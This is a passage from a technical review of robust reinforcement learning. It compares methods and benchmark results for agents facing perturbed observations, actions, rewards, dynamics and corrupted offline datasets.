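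The result rests on much narrower assumptions than this suggests. It requires finitely many states and actions, and an adversary that can choose its changes separately in each state. The ball also includes impossible transitions, because it doesn't require the changed probabilities to sum to 1. If all 100 states had a value of 50, no valid change in transitions could hurt the agent, yet the formula would still subtract a penalty. Requiring the changes to sum to zero replaces $\|v\|$ with the length of the vector of the values' deviations from their mean. In the earlier example, that length is 100 instead of 510, so the exchange rate falls from 505 to 99.

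The proof that planning with these penalties finds the best policy also limits the transition budget. The budget must be less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal S|})$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. In the example, this limit is 0.00101. A second limit, which Derman and colleagues find hard to interpret, simplifies to the smallest transition probability from each state. In a maze where an agent can reach only neighbouring cells, that probability is zero, so the proof allows no transition budget. The extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), keeps both limits.

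The 2021 experiments measured computing time on a grid of 25 cells. Evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalties and 54.8 seconds with a direct search for the worst model, and the two methods gave the same value. This suggests that planning is faster with the penalties, but the experiments didn't test how agents perform after a disturbance.

In Derman and colleagues' framework, the ordinary entropy bonus corresponds to a set of changed rewards with the transitions held at their normal values, so by itself it gives no protection against changed dynamics. They criticise Eysenbach and Levine for treating rewards and dynamics separately, which leaves it unclear what happens when an adversary changes both.

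For robots, the penalty needs a different form, because $\|v\|$ would run over infinitely many states. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, therefore limit changes to the parameters of the transition function. When no model is available, they use the observed next state as a parameter, treating it as the centre of a Gaussian distribution. The adversary then displaces the next state, much as in the method of Kuang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to SAC and report better performance than ordinary SAC under changed physics and on a real four-legged robot, so SAC's entropy bonus had left room for improvement. Liu and colleagues also improved on SAC by adding an action adversary.

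### Putting the reward into the state

In principle, a defence against changed transitions could also cover changed rewards. Eysenbach and Levine suggest adding the latest reward to the state as an extra coordinate and scoring the agent by the sum of that coordinate over the episode. Corrupting a reward then changes a transition, so an agent robust to every change in transitions would also be robust to corrupted rewards.

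Practical defences don't cover every such change. For example, varying a robot's mass or disturbing its motors during training never makes the simulator record a reward of 5 for a step that earned 3, so the agent gets no practice with false rewards, wherever the program stores them.

Including the reward in the defence as an extra state coordinate may not help either. If an adversary can shift every part of the next state, including the reward, by up to $\epsilon$, it will lower the reward by $\epsilon$ at every step, whatever the agent does. In episodes of fixed length, every policy then loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Derman and colleagues' penalty does affect the policy, because their adversary has to divide its budget among the actions before the agent draws one.

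Reward corruption also causes harm during learning, and representing it as a transition doesn't help a learning algorithm recognise false rewards in its training data.

### Recent tests of the bonus

Too large an entropy bonus can make agents less robust to noisy observations. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents that control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, at three levels of observation noise. Raising the entropy coefficient to an intermediate value made the agents more robust on both systems. Raising it further continued to improve robustness on the Lorenz equations but reduced it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, most clearly at the highest coefficient. The best coefficient for one task may therefore be harmful in another, even when the type of perturbation is the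 same.

The bonus can also prevent an agent from learning the task. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that maximum-entropy methods can fail on control problems that require precise actions, including some that algorithms without the bonus can solve. On such problems, a coefficient large enough to provide robustness may be too large for the agent to learn a competent policy.

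## Learning from datasets with corrupted observations, actions, rewards or transitions

False rewards harm an agent only while it is learning, and offline reinforcement learning is a convenient setting for studying them. An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps without acting in the environment, which is useful where experiments are expensive or dangerous, as in healthcare or driving. Faulty sensors, careless data entry or deliberate tampering can put false values into the records.

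### Errors in a record

A record has four fields: the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Each perturbation family becomes an error in one field. An error in $s$ corrupts the observation, and an error in $s'$ corrupts the dynamics, because the record then shows the environment moving to a state it didn't reach. A reward perturbation is therefore the same kind of error as the other three.

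After training, the agent acts in a clean environment, with accurate sensors and normal physics. Robustness transfers here if a learning algorithm that copes with errors in one field of the dataset also copes with errors in another.

Errors in a dataset only loosely resemble the disturbances of earlier sections. A motor that delivers the wrong torque changes how the robot moves, and the agent has to recover, whereas a torque that is recorded incorrectly makes only the record false, because the robot moved normally.

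In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states separately, each in 30 per cent of the records. For random corruption, they added an error to every number in the state, action or next state, of up to one standard deviation of that number across the dataset. They replaced rewards with random values between −30 and 30, because smaller errors did little harm. For adversarial corruption, they used a value function trained on clean data to search, within the same limits, for the state, action or next state with the lowest value, and they reversed the sign of rewards.

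Errors in three of the fields are measured in standard deviations, but reward errors are sized separately. A finding that algorithms cope better with false rewards than with false states therefore depends partly on the size chosen for the reward errors.

### Which errors implicit Q-learning withstands

Offline algorithms easily overestimate the value of actions that are missing from the data, since the agent can't try them and discover the mistake. To counter this, CQL and EDAC lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. Behaviour cloning avoids the problem by copying the recorded actions, including bad ones.

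Implicit Q-learning (IQL) also copies recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. It fits $Q(s,a)$ to the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, and fits $V(s)$ to a value somewhat above the average $Q$ of the actions recorded in similar states. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta A(s,a)}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

With $\beta = 3$, an action that is 0.5 better than $V$ has a weight of 4.5, and one that is 0.5 worse has a weight of 0.22.

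Yang and colleagues trained each algorithm, including RIQL, their improved version of IQL, on records collected while a SAC agent was learning to control HalfCheetah, Walker2d or Hopper. The table shows each algorithm's average score over the three robots, with random errors first and adversarial errors second. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Algorithm | Observations | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
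|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 / 22.9 | 25.7 / 11.6 | 23.8 / 23.8 | 23.8 / 23.8 |
| EDAC | 1.0 / 12.4 | 77.1 / 33.4 | 15.2 / 39.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| CQL | 23.7 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 19.0 | 57.6 / 38.3 | 9.9 / 1.0 |
| IQL | 33.5 / 34.4 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 |
| RIQL | 39.4 / 52.2 | 72.7 / 53.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 | 57.6 / 54.0 |

EDAC is the clearest example of robustness failing to transfer. Under random errors, it had the highest score of all for corrupted actions but scored about 1 for corrupted observations and next states. Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4 per cent of its clean score under random errors, but that score was only 24. It never uses rewards or next states, so errors in them can't affect it, just as false readings couldn't affect the trolley agent that ignored its sensor.

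Corrupted observations did less damage to CQL and RIQL when an adversary chose them than when they were random. The adversary targeted the value function of a separate EDAC agent, so its choices weren't necessarily the most damaging for other algorithms.

Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL withstands corrupted observations, actions and rewards but not corrupted next states. They attribute its robustness to imitation. A wrong value estimate can make the policy copy the wrong records, but it doesn't push it towards actions absent from the data. When they kept IQL's value functions but trained the policy to follow the gradient of $Q$, its score under mixed corruption fell to nearly zero, below that of behaviour cloning.

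They attribute the weakness to the targets for $Q$. Corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution of these targets, $r + \gamma V(s')$, but corrupted next states made it heavy-tailed, with a few targets extremely far from the rest. IQL minimises squared error, so a target that is off by 20 adds 400 times as much to the loss as one that is off by 1. The extreme targets probably arise because IQL fits $V$ only to the first state of each transition, and has to extrapolate when $s'$ is corrupted. The errors then spread because IQL trains $V$ on $Q$.

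However, the ranking of the fields depends on the data. On Hopper, IQL scored 52.0 with corrupted observations and 1.3 with corrupted next states, but on HalfCheetah it scored 21.4 and 36.7. The results differ even more in further experiments by the same group, which also used random errors. Each cell gives IQL's average score, then RIQL's.

| Dataset | Observations | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
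|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots, records from a learning agent | 33.5 / 39.4 | 63.3 / 72.7 | 59.1 / 70.5 | 18.6 / 57.6 |
| Three robots, half the records from an expert | 55.1 / 85.7 | 93.0 / 99.7 | 94.2 / 99.1 | 83.5 / 96.5 |
| Four AntMaze tasks | 4.8 / 20.7 | 49.0 / 47.8 | 5.6 / 33.0 | 18.1 / 36.6 |

With expert records, corrupted observations harmed IQL more than corrupted next states did on every robot. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and rewards are sparse, IQL coped only with corrupted actions, even though the errors affected fewer records and those in states were smaller.

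Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the value that IQL loses through corruption. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $N$ is the number of records, $\zeta$ is the total corruption and $M$ measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. Errors in rewards and transitions count in full towards $\zeta$, while errors in observations and actions count only logarithmically. The bound shrinks as the dataset grows only if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$. If 30 per cent of the records are always corrupted to the same degree, it doesn't shrink at all. The proof also assumes that IQL has already found the correct value function, which is the step that false next states disrupt.

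### The three parts of RIQL

RIQL (robust IQL) keeps the imitation step and changes how the algorithm processes states and learns values. First, it normalises every number in a state by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed over the $s$ and $s'$ fields together. This stops readings with large values from dominating. Earlier work found little benefit from normalising clean data, but here it helped against errors in all four fields.

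Second, RIQL replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors:

$$\ell_\delta(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x| \le \delta,\\ |x| - \delta/2 & \text{if } |x| > \delta.\end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 1$, the Huber loss for an error of 20 is 19.5, whereas half the squared error would be 200. Its gradient with respect to the error is also no larger than for an error of 1. In the ablations, which remove one part at a time, the Huber loss mattered most for corrupted rewards and next states, and less for observations and actions. A proof shows that it recovers the correct values from heavy-tailed targets, but only if the errors average to zero. An adversary that always picks next states with low values violates that assumption.

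The third part trains several $Q$-functions and uses a low quantile of their estimates. Suppose five $Q$-functions estimate the value of a corrupted record as 40, 52, 55, 58 and 60. The mean is 53, but the 0.1 quantile is 44.8. For a clean record with estimates of 54, 55, 55, 56 and 57, the mean is 55.4 and the 0.1 quantile is 54.4. Using the quantile instead of the mean lowers the corrupted record's value by about 8 points and the clean record's by only 1, so the policy copies the corrupted record less. Ordinary IQL takes the lower of two estimates, which has a similar effect but can keep lowering the values when next states are corrupted. The quantile helped mainly with corrupted observations and actions.

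Yang and colleagues tuned the number of $Q$-functions, the quantile and $\delta$ separately for each robot and each corrupted field. On HalfCheetah with random errors, for example, $\delta$ was 0.1 for observations and 3 for next states. RIQL's scores by field therefore come from different hyperparameter settings, and choosing among these settings requires knowing which field is corrupted.

Imitation can fail when the recorded actions contain large adversarial errors. When Yang and colleagues doubled the size of random action errors on Walker2d, RIQL's score hardly changed, from 84.6 to 82.9, but when they doubled the size of adversarial ones, it fell from 66.1 to 7.9. The policy in these tests learns a weighted average of the actions recorded in similar states, so random errors probably cancel out, while an adversary's errors can all push in a harmful direction.

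### Several corrupted fields at once

Yang and colleagues also corrupted all four fields independently, each in 20 per cent of the records, so about 59 per cent of records had at least one error. RIQL outperformed the other algorithms with a single group of settings, and the Huber loss contributed most. These results appear only as plots.

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests a harder version, in which all the fields are corrupted at once, each at a rate of 30 per cent. Averaged over random and adversarial errors, behaviour cloning scored 16.0, IQL 18.3 and RIQL 20.3. RIQL had averaged between 56 and 60 when only one field was corrupted. An algorithm can therefore cope fairly well with errors in each field separately and still fail when they occur together.

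The paper's own method, TRACER, scored 24.5. For each record, it learns a distribution of possible returns instead of a single value. It also trains small networks to predict the record's state, action and reward from the other fields and the estimated return, which ties the estimate to all the fields. The more spread out the distribution is, the less the record counts in this part of training. TRACER measures the spread by the distribution's entropy $\mathcal H$ and weights the record by $1/e^{\mathcal H}$, so raising $\mathcal H$ by 1 reduces the weight to 37 per cent of what it was. Corrupted records tended to have higher entropy than clean ones, increasingly so as training went on.

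TRACER did only slightly better than RIQL overall when one field was corrupted, scoring 61.1 to RIQL's 60.0 under random errors and 58.1 to 56.2 under adversarial ones. Its averages were higher than RIQL's when observations or actions were corrupted, but equal or slightly lower when rewards or next states were.

### Predicting actions from a sequence

TRACER and RIQL both learn a state's value partly from their own estimate of the next state's value, so one corrupted record can affect the estimates for other states. The Decision Transformer instead predicts each action from recent states and actions and the sum of rewards still to come in the episode, without estimating values. At test time, the user specifies a high sum and the network outputs the actions. If one state in the sequence is corrupted, the others still give information about where the robot is.

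Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, made this approach more robust with three additions and called the result the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT):

- During training, RDT randomly drops parts of the network's internal representation of each input, so that the network relies less on any one feature.
- Each recorded action or reward has a weight of $e^{-\beta x^2}$, where $x$ is the network's error in predicting it. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 0.78 for an error of 0.5 and 0.02 for an error of 2.
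- Halfway through training, RDT starts replacing actions or rewards that are far from its predictions with the predictions themselves. By then, 80 to 90 per cent of the actions it flags really are corrupted.

RDT doesn't correct states, because predicting them amounts to learning the environment's dynamics, and trying to do so lowered performance. It corrects actions only in tests with corrupted actions, and rewards only in tests with corrupted rewards, so its results also depend on knowing which part of the data is corrupted.

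Xu and colleagues store whole episodes, in which the next state of one step is also the observation at the following step, so a single field holds both. Yang and colleagues corrupt the two copies independently, which is often less realistic because a sensor error would normally appear in both.

The main tests used small datasets, such as a tenth of the records for the simulated robots. With random errors, RDT averaged 53.6 for corrupted states, 56.3 for actions and 63.5 for rewards, while RIQL averaged 25.4, 28.0 and 34.7. The original Decision Transformer scored between the two in all three cases. RDT had the highest score in 24 of 27 settings.

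On the full HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper datasets, the ranking depends on which field is corrupted. The table compares average scores from three papers under random errors.

| Method | Tested in | Observations | Actions | Rewards | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | RIQL paper | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 |
| Decision Transformer | RIQL paper | 51.1 | 20.7 | 60.9 | same as observations |
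| TRACER | TRACER paper | 43.2 | 74.1 | 70.4 | 56.5 |
| RIQL | RDT paper | 22.7 | 57.8 | 60.4 | same as observations |
| Decision Transformer | RDT paper | 42.1 | 52.4 | 52.3 | same as observations |
| RDT | RDT paper | 46.9 | 54.0 | 59.0 | same as observations |

Sequence models do best with corrupted observations, while RIQL and TRACER do best with corrupted actions and rewards. This holds in the RDT paper's own tests, even though Xu and colleagues say RIQL may have needed more training than they gave it. Small differences in scores between papers mean little, because the same algorithm can score very differently on nominally the same test. With corrupted actions, for example, the Decision Transformer scored 20.7 in one paper and 52.4 in another.

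Xu and Chen (2025) extend these methods in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They note that even robust algorithms fail when observations, or several fields at once, are corrupted. They suggest that corrupted data lead training to fragile solutions, where a slight change in the network's parameters raises the loss sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for parameters around which the loss stays low. Adding it to IQL and RIQL improved both algorithms under random and adversarial corruption. It changes only the optimiser, so one could combine it with other defences.

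*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies agents that first learn from a corrupted dataset and then continue learning in the environment, where the new records are also corrupted. In its mixed setting, the dataset has false next states, and the later records have false rewards as well.

These results don't show that any one method is best for all four fields. RDT has the strongest results on small datasets, but its tests leave out TRACER and don't treat next states as a separate field.

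### Corrupted training data followed by a disturbance in use

Xu and colleagues also tested whether agents trained on corrupted data could withstand perturbed observations after training. The training data had random errors in states, actions and rewards. One attack added random noise to the observations, while the other tried 50 random perturbations and kept the one that most changed the action of a separate IQL policy.

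RDT's performance stayed stable up to the largest perturbation, while RIQL and the original Decision Transformer lost much of theirs. RORL, an offline method designed to withstand false observations after training, failed on these tasks because its training data were corrupted. Its robustness to those observations therefore didn't transfer to errors in the training data.

RDT's success is less conclusive. The second attack was designed around another agent's policy, so an adversary retrained against RDT might have done more damage. The clearest gains were in a simulated kitchen and on tasks with a robotic hand, and Xu and colleagues leave improvements on the walking and running robots to future work. All the agents compared had trained on corrupted data. Testing RDT after training on clean data would show whether the corrupted data helped prepare it for false observations or its design was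 enough.

Qiao and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the data are accurate but some come from a robot with different dynamics. They used an existing method, IGDF, to train a policy on data from a normal Hopper and from one with restricted joints. When they altered the normal Hopper's joints, the policy's return fell by 40.9 per cent under a medium change and 72.4 per cent under a large one. The losses were greater when the policy had trained on only a tenth of the normal Hopper's data. Training on two kinds of dynamics was therefore not enough to prepare the policy for a third.

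## Testing one agent under many disturbances: safe-control-gym and Robust-Gymnasium

Most experiments on transfer use different robots, budgets and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. A benchmark suite can subject the same agent to disturbances at several points in the control loop. Safe-control-gym, an open-source suite of small control tasks, has built-in disturbances for observations, actions and dynamics. Robust-Gymnasium can also disturb rewards, and it has many more tasks.

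### Five shapes of disturbance on a cart and pole

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) used safe-control-gym to test four algorithms on a cart that balances a pole. PPO and SAC are ordinary algorithms, RARL trains against an adversary, and RAP, the method of Vinitsky and colleagues, trains against a population of adversaries. The agents faced no other disturbances in training.

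Each test disturbance changed the four numbers the agent observes, changed the force on the cart, or tapped the pole. The taps count as dynamics perturbations. Each disturbance followed one of five patterns over time: random noise, a step that starts early and stays, an impulse that lasts two time steps, a sawtooth wave, or a triangle wave.

The score measures how close the system stays to its goal, averaged over 25 episodes. When an episode ends early, the average covers only the steps that took place, so if an agent balances the pole well for 50 steps and then drops it, its score may fall only slightly. The table summarises the plotted results.

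| Pattern | Taps on the pole | Actions | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Steady decline for all | Little effect, RAP best | Little effect, PPO best at high levels |
| Step | Large losses at low force | PPO nearly perfect up to 5 newtons | PPO best overall |
| Impulse | Sudden failure, PPO best | Sudden failure, RAP worst | Almost no effect |
| Sawtooth | Low scores for all | PPO best | Scores soon fall to zero |
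| Triangle | Slightly worse than sawtooth | Slightly worse than sawtooth | Scores fall to zero even sooner |

The results only partly support Glossop and colleagues' conclusion that the agents withstand disturbances to actions better than the other two kinds. The agents handled noise in actions and observations about equally well, and impulses harmed performance more when applied to actions than to observations. Only the two waves were clearly more harmful when applied to observations.

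### Whether the agents or the disturbance sizes explain the result

The researchers chose each range of disturbances so that most agents survived the lowest levels and all of them failed at the highest. Observation errors and forces have no common unit, so these levels can't show which the agents handle better.

Forces on the cart and taps on the pole are both measured in newtons, but equal forces have different effects. In the idealised cart-and-pole equations given earlier, a force $f$ on the cart gives the pole an angular acceleration of size $f/(Ml)$, while the same force on the pole's tip gives it $f/(ml)$. With the default masses of 1 for the cart and 0.1 for the pole, the second is ten times as large. The motor can also cancel a push on the cart by pushing back, but it can only counter a tap on the pole indirectly. The gap between action and dynamics disturbances therefore probably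 reflects the physics of the task at least as much as anything the agents learned.

The other main conclusion of Glossop and colleagues is that RARL and RAP did no better overall than ordinary algorithms against noise and fixed waveforms. The tests did not include a retrained adversary, although both methods prepare agents for an opponent trained to find their weaknesses.

Training on the disturbances didn't help much either. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP with random noise at one of the three points, then tested them with noise at the same point. Agents trained without noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Training with noisy observations reduced the score to nearly zero. When PPO was trained with taps on the pole, doubling the length of training didn't solve the problem. The agents trained on disturbances are therefore a poor reference for how much protection was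 possible.

### Cross-family results for forces, actions and random physics

The paper's supplement has more evidence on transfer. RARL trained against an adversary that tapped the pole, RAP trained against adversaries that disturbed the actions, and each agent was tested on both kinds of disturbance. The table gives the root-mean-square error, where lower is better. The RARL column uses an adversary strength of 0.5, which worked best against taps, and the RAP column shows the range over four strengths.

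| Test | PPO | RARL | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.22 | 2.98 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Action noise, standard deviation 3 | 0.26 | 2.28 | 0.26 to 1.58 |
| Taps of up to 1 newton | 20.1 | 8.1 | 16.4 to 19.8 |
| Taps of up to 3 newtons | 25.5 | 11.5 | 25.1 to 28.2 |
| Physical parameters times 1.5 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 16.9 to 17.6 |

Training with disturbed actions gave almost no protection against changed physics, with RAP's error at most 4 per cent lower than PPO's. This is compatible with the earlier gains on robots with a different mass, because this test also lengthened the pole, an effect that changing the motor's force can't reproduce. The action noise also hardly affected PPO, so RAP had little to learn from it.

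RARL's error was 60 per cent lower than PPO's under small taps and 67 per cent lower under changed physics, so its robustness transferred between two dynamics perturbations. Its error was already 14 times PPO's without any disturbance and almost nine times PPO's under action noise, so the noise itself did RARL no extra harm. The results are also irregular, since RARL with a strength of 0.1 did worse than PPO under taps, and the table gives no measure of variation between runs.

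Domain randomisation transferred more broadly. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO on random pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses. The widest ranges reduced the error under taps from 20.6 to 1.5, and reduced it from 2.53 to 0.35 under combined observation and action noise, which was absent from training. The ordinary agent's error in the noise test had a standard deviation of 5.96, which would fit a pole that fell in about one run in eight. Training on varied physics may therefore have prevented occasional falls, although the combined test can't show which kind of noise caused them. On a simulated quadrotor following a circular path, agents trained with domain randomisation learned the task poorly and had an advantage only when the quadrotor was lighter than normal.

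WCPG, an algorithm based on SAC, trains without disturbances but maximises the average of its worst outcomes. Across four settings, its error under combined noise was between 0.32 and 0.65, compared with 2.14 for PPO, and it also did better under taps and changed physics. However, the setting that Glossop and colleagues equate with maximising the ordinary average had the lowest error, 0.32. The gain may therefore come from SAC rather than from the focus on worst outcomes.

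### Disruptors in Robust-Gymnasium

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a much larger suite, *Robust Gymnasium*, with more than sixty tasks. These include simple games, walking robots, robotic hands, tasks with safety limits and teams of agents. Gu, Shi and colleagues report that an earlier suite, RRLS (2024), has six MuJoCo tasks and covers only changes to the environment.

Robust-Gymnasium disturbs the loop through components called disruptors, one each for observations, actions and the environment. The observation disruptor can also corrupt the reward. As an example of the environment disruptor, one setting changes gravity for the four-legged Ant in each episode $i$:

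$$g_i = 14.715 + 4.905\sin(0.5\,i).$$

Gravity then varies between 9.81 m/s², its normal value on Earth, and twice that. Users can combine disruptors, apply them at every step or occasionally, and switch them on during training, testing or both. Some tasks don't support every disruptor.

The disturbances can be random or adversarial. In one adversarial option, a language model receives the current state and reward and returns a false state for the agent to observe. On Ant, this lowered PPO's return more than uniform random noise did.

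The experiments cover ten algorithms. For most of them, the same disruptor was active in training and testing, so the table lists it only once.

| Algorithm | Task | Disrupted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | HalfCheetah | Observations or actions, in testing only | Scores given below |
| PPO | HalfCheetah | Rewards, in training only | Higher score than without noise |
| PPO | HalfCheetah, Ant | Observations or actions | Lower scores |
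| SAC | HalfCheetah | Observations | Lower scores |
| OMPO | Ant, Hopper | Gravity and wind, or body shape | Lower scores |
| RSC, ATLA, DBC | Opening a door, lifting an object | Positions and colours | RSC more robust than the others |
| PCRPO, CRPO | Walker2d with safety limits | Actions, observed safety costs or observations | PCRPO withstands the first two, both decline under the third |
| MAPPO, IPPO | HalfCheetah controlled by two agents | Observations, actions or rewards | Lower scores |

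Exact scores are available only for PPO on HalfCheetah. An agent trained without disturbances scored 5751. Observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered the score to 901, and the same amount of action noise lowered it to 3790. At a standard deviation of 0.15, the agent scored 616 with observation noise and 3072 with action noise. Observation noise therefore reduced performance more here too, although equal standard deviations don't make the two disturbances equally severe.

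Agents trained with noisy rewards did better than the ordinary agent in a clean test, scoring 6812 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and 6351 when it was 0.15. Gu and colleagues suggest that disturbances in training can improve normal performance. Noise that averages to zero doesn't necessarily mislead the agent much, but the scores have no error bars, so the improvement could be variation between training runs.

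These results fill only a small part of the transfer table described at the start. For HalfCheetah, they give the undefended agent's return without disturbance, with false observations and with disturbed actions, but not under changed dynamics. The reward-trained agent has a score only in the undisturbed column. The plots show several specialists tested on their own disturbance, but none tested on another. ATLA comes closest to a transfer test, because it was designed for false observations and was tested here with objects in new positions. However, those changes were also present during training, and there is no undefended agent to compare it with.

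Gu and colleagues' software lets users choose the disruptors for training and testing separately, so it could produce the missing results. *RobustRLlib*, the 2026 comparison of 17 algorithms, covers far more combinations of settings.

### When two disturbances cost more together than apart

Several disturbances can also occur at once, as when a robot with a bad sensor carries a heavy load. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fuz-RL* that one can't predict the combined harm by adding up the separate effects.

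The undefended trolley agent from the linear problem is a simple example. Its worst deviation is 0.83 under observation errors, 1.67 under action disturbances, and 2.5 under both, which is exactly the sum of the first two. But if the cost is the squared deviation, the separate costs are 0.69 and 2.78, while the joint cost is 6.25, or 1.8 times their sum.

The joint loss can also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. In the HalfCheetah tests by Gu and colleagues, observation noise lowered PPO's score by 4850 points and action noise lowered it by 1961. Together these exceed the agent's undisturbed score of 5751, so the joint loss could equal their sum only if the combined noise drove the score down to −1060. Losses that grow faster than the deviation are therefore easier to see with small disturbances than with ones that already remove most of the return.

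Wan and colleagues describe such interactions with a fuzzy measure $m$, which gives every set of disturbances a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 0 for no disturbances and 1 for all of them, and adding a disturbance never lowers it. Unlike probabilities, the weights of separate sets don't have to add up. They follow the rule

$$m(A\cup B) = m(A)+m(B)+\lambda\,m(A)\,m(B),$$

where $A$ and $B$ have no disturbance in common. A positive $\lambda$ means that disturbances do more harm together, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary probabilities. For the trolley, dividing each cost by the joint cost gives a weight of 1/9 for the observation error and 4/9 for the action disturbance. The two together must have weight 1, so $\lambda = 9$.

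The Choquet integral then averages an agent's values under the different disturbances. When $\lambda$ is positive, it gives each disturbance at least its own weight and assigns whatever is left to the lowest value. Suppose an agent's value is 50 with the observation error and 80 with the action disturbance. The spare weight of 4/9 goes to the observation error, and the result is

$$\tfrac59\cdot 50 + \tfrac49\cdot 80 = 63.3.$$

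An ordinary average with weights in the same 1-to-4 proportion would be 74. The interaction therefore makes the estimate more cautious, without the program having to search for the worst possible dynamics.

Wan and colleagues present a proof that training with this integral is equivalent to solving a robust problem with the worst dynamics, assuming that the allowed weightings include the worst case. In the example, the worst case would put all the weight on the value of 50, but the action disturbance always gets at least 4/9. The method also gives every disturbance a positive weight, so its estimate is generally less pessimistic than the worst case.

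### What Fuz-RL actually weights

In practice, Fuz-RL adds random noise to the next state at several strengths (usually ten) and estimates the value at each one. A small network then assigns weights to these noise levels. This resembles the displaced-state training of Kuang and colleagues, but Fuz-RL averages over random displacements instead of using the worst one. Because observation, action and dynamics disturbances don't get separate weights, the measure describes interactions between noise levels, not between different types of disturbance such as a bad sensor and a weak motor.

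The published formulas also leave it unclear whether the method models any interaction. According to the main text, the network ends in a softmax, so the individual weights sum to 1. $\lambda$ must then be 0, which reduces the Choquet integral to an ordinary weighted average. The appendix mentions a sigmoid instead, which would allow other sums. Even with a positive $\lambda$, the printed formula for rewards gives the spare weight to the higher values, which would raise the example's 63.3 to 76.7 and make the agent less cautious. The code may differ from the paper, so the experiments can't be taken as evidence for the theory until someone checks the code.

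In one experiment that varied the number of noise levels, 5 to 15 levels worked best. A more informative control would weight all levels equally, to show whether the learned weights matter.

### Fuz-RL against RAMU

Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which try to earn a high return while limiting violations of a safety rule. They compared the results with those of RAMU, an existing robust method for safe reinforcement learning. The tasks came from safe-control-gym and required a cart-pole or a quadrotor to stay in place or follow a path.

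The tests applied random noise to the observations, a push to the actions that lasted 80 steps and then faded, or random changes to physical properties such as pole length and quadrotor mass. The table compares RAMU with Fuz-CUP, one of the three combinations. Each cell gives the return and the proportion of safety violations, first for Fuz-CUP and then for RAMU.

| Task | Observations | Actions | Dynamics |
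|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, stay in place | 40, 0.26 / 35, 0.49 | 87, 0.23 / 86, 0.28 | 74, 0.25 / 86, 0.20 |
| Cart-pole, follow a path | 61, 0.24 / 67, 0.22 | 106, 0.18 / 70, 0.18 | 100, 0.14 / 79, 0.14 |
| Quadrotor, stay in place | 142, 0.05 / 146, 0.06 | 94, 0.39 / 28, 0.59 | 139, 0.14 / 120, 0.17 |
| Quadrotor, follow a path | 175, 0.04 / 176, 0.05 | 112, 0.33 / 61, 0.53 | 168, 0.12 / 123, 0.31 |

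Fuz-CUP's advantage was largest under disturbed actions and small or absent under false observations. Across all three combinations, Fuz-RL had a higher return than RAMU in 30 of 36 comparisons. Wan and colleagues report lower risk in 19 of the 36 (52.8 per cent), but three of these were ties. Fuz-RL was strictly safer in only 16, so its advantage over RAMU is mainly in return.

Adding Fuz-RL to an algorithm raised the return in 31 of 36 cases. In a simulated power grid, it also raised the return by 12 per cent under observation noise and 9 per cent under action noise, but by only 1.5 per cent when the generators' properties changed.

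These experiments test each agent under three perturbation families, which few studies do. But the table has no scores without disturbances, so readers can't tell how much each disturbance reduced the return. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the agents were trained under the same disturbances, in which case their scores would not measure transfer.

For the coupled tests, Wan and colleagues describe applying all three disturbances together in both training and testing. They compare Fuz-RL with RAMU under these conditions only in plots. They also label further tests on Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of navigation tasks, as "multi-source", but mention only observation noise when describing the test setting. Measuring whether the effects are additive would require each agent's return with no disturbance, with each disturbance alone and with all three together, at the same strengths.

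## Vision-language-action robot policies under perturbed inputs and outputs

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put both moka pots on the stove". Developers usually start from a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Some then tune it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. Many VLAs output a short sequence of actions at once, so they can't react to a disturbance until the sequence ends.

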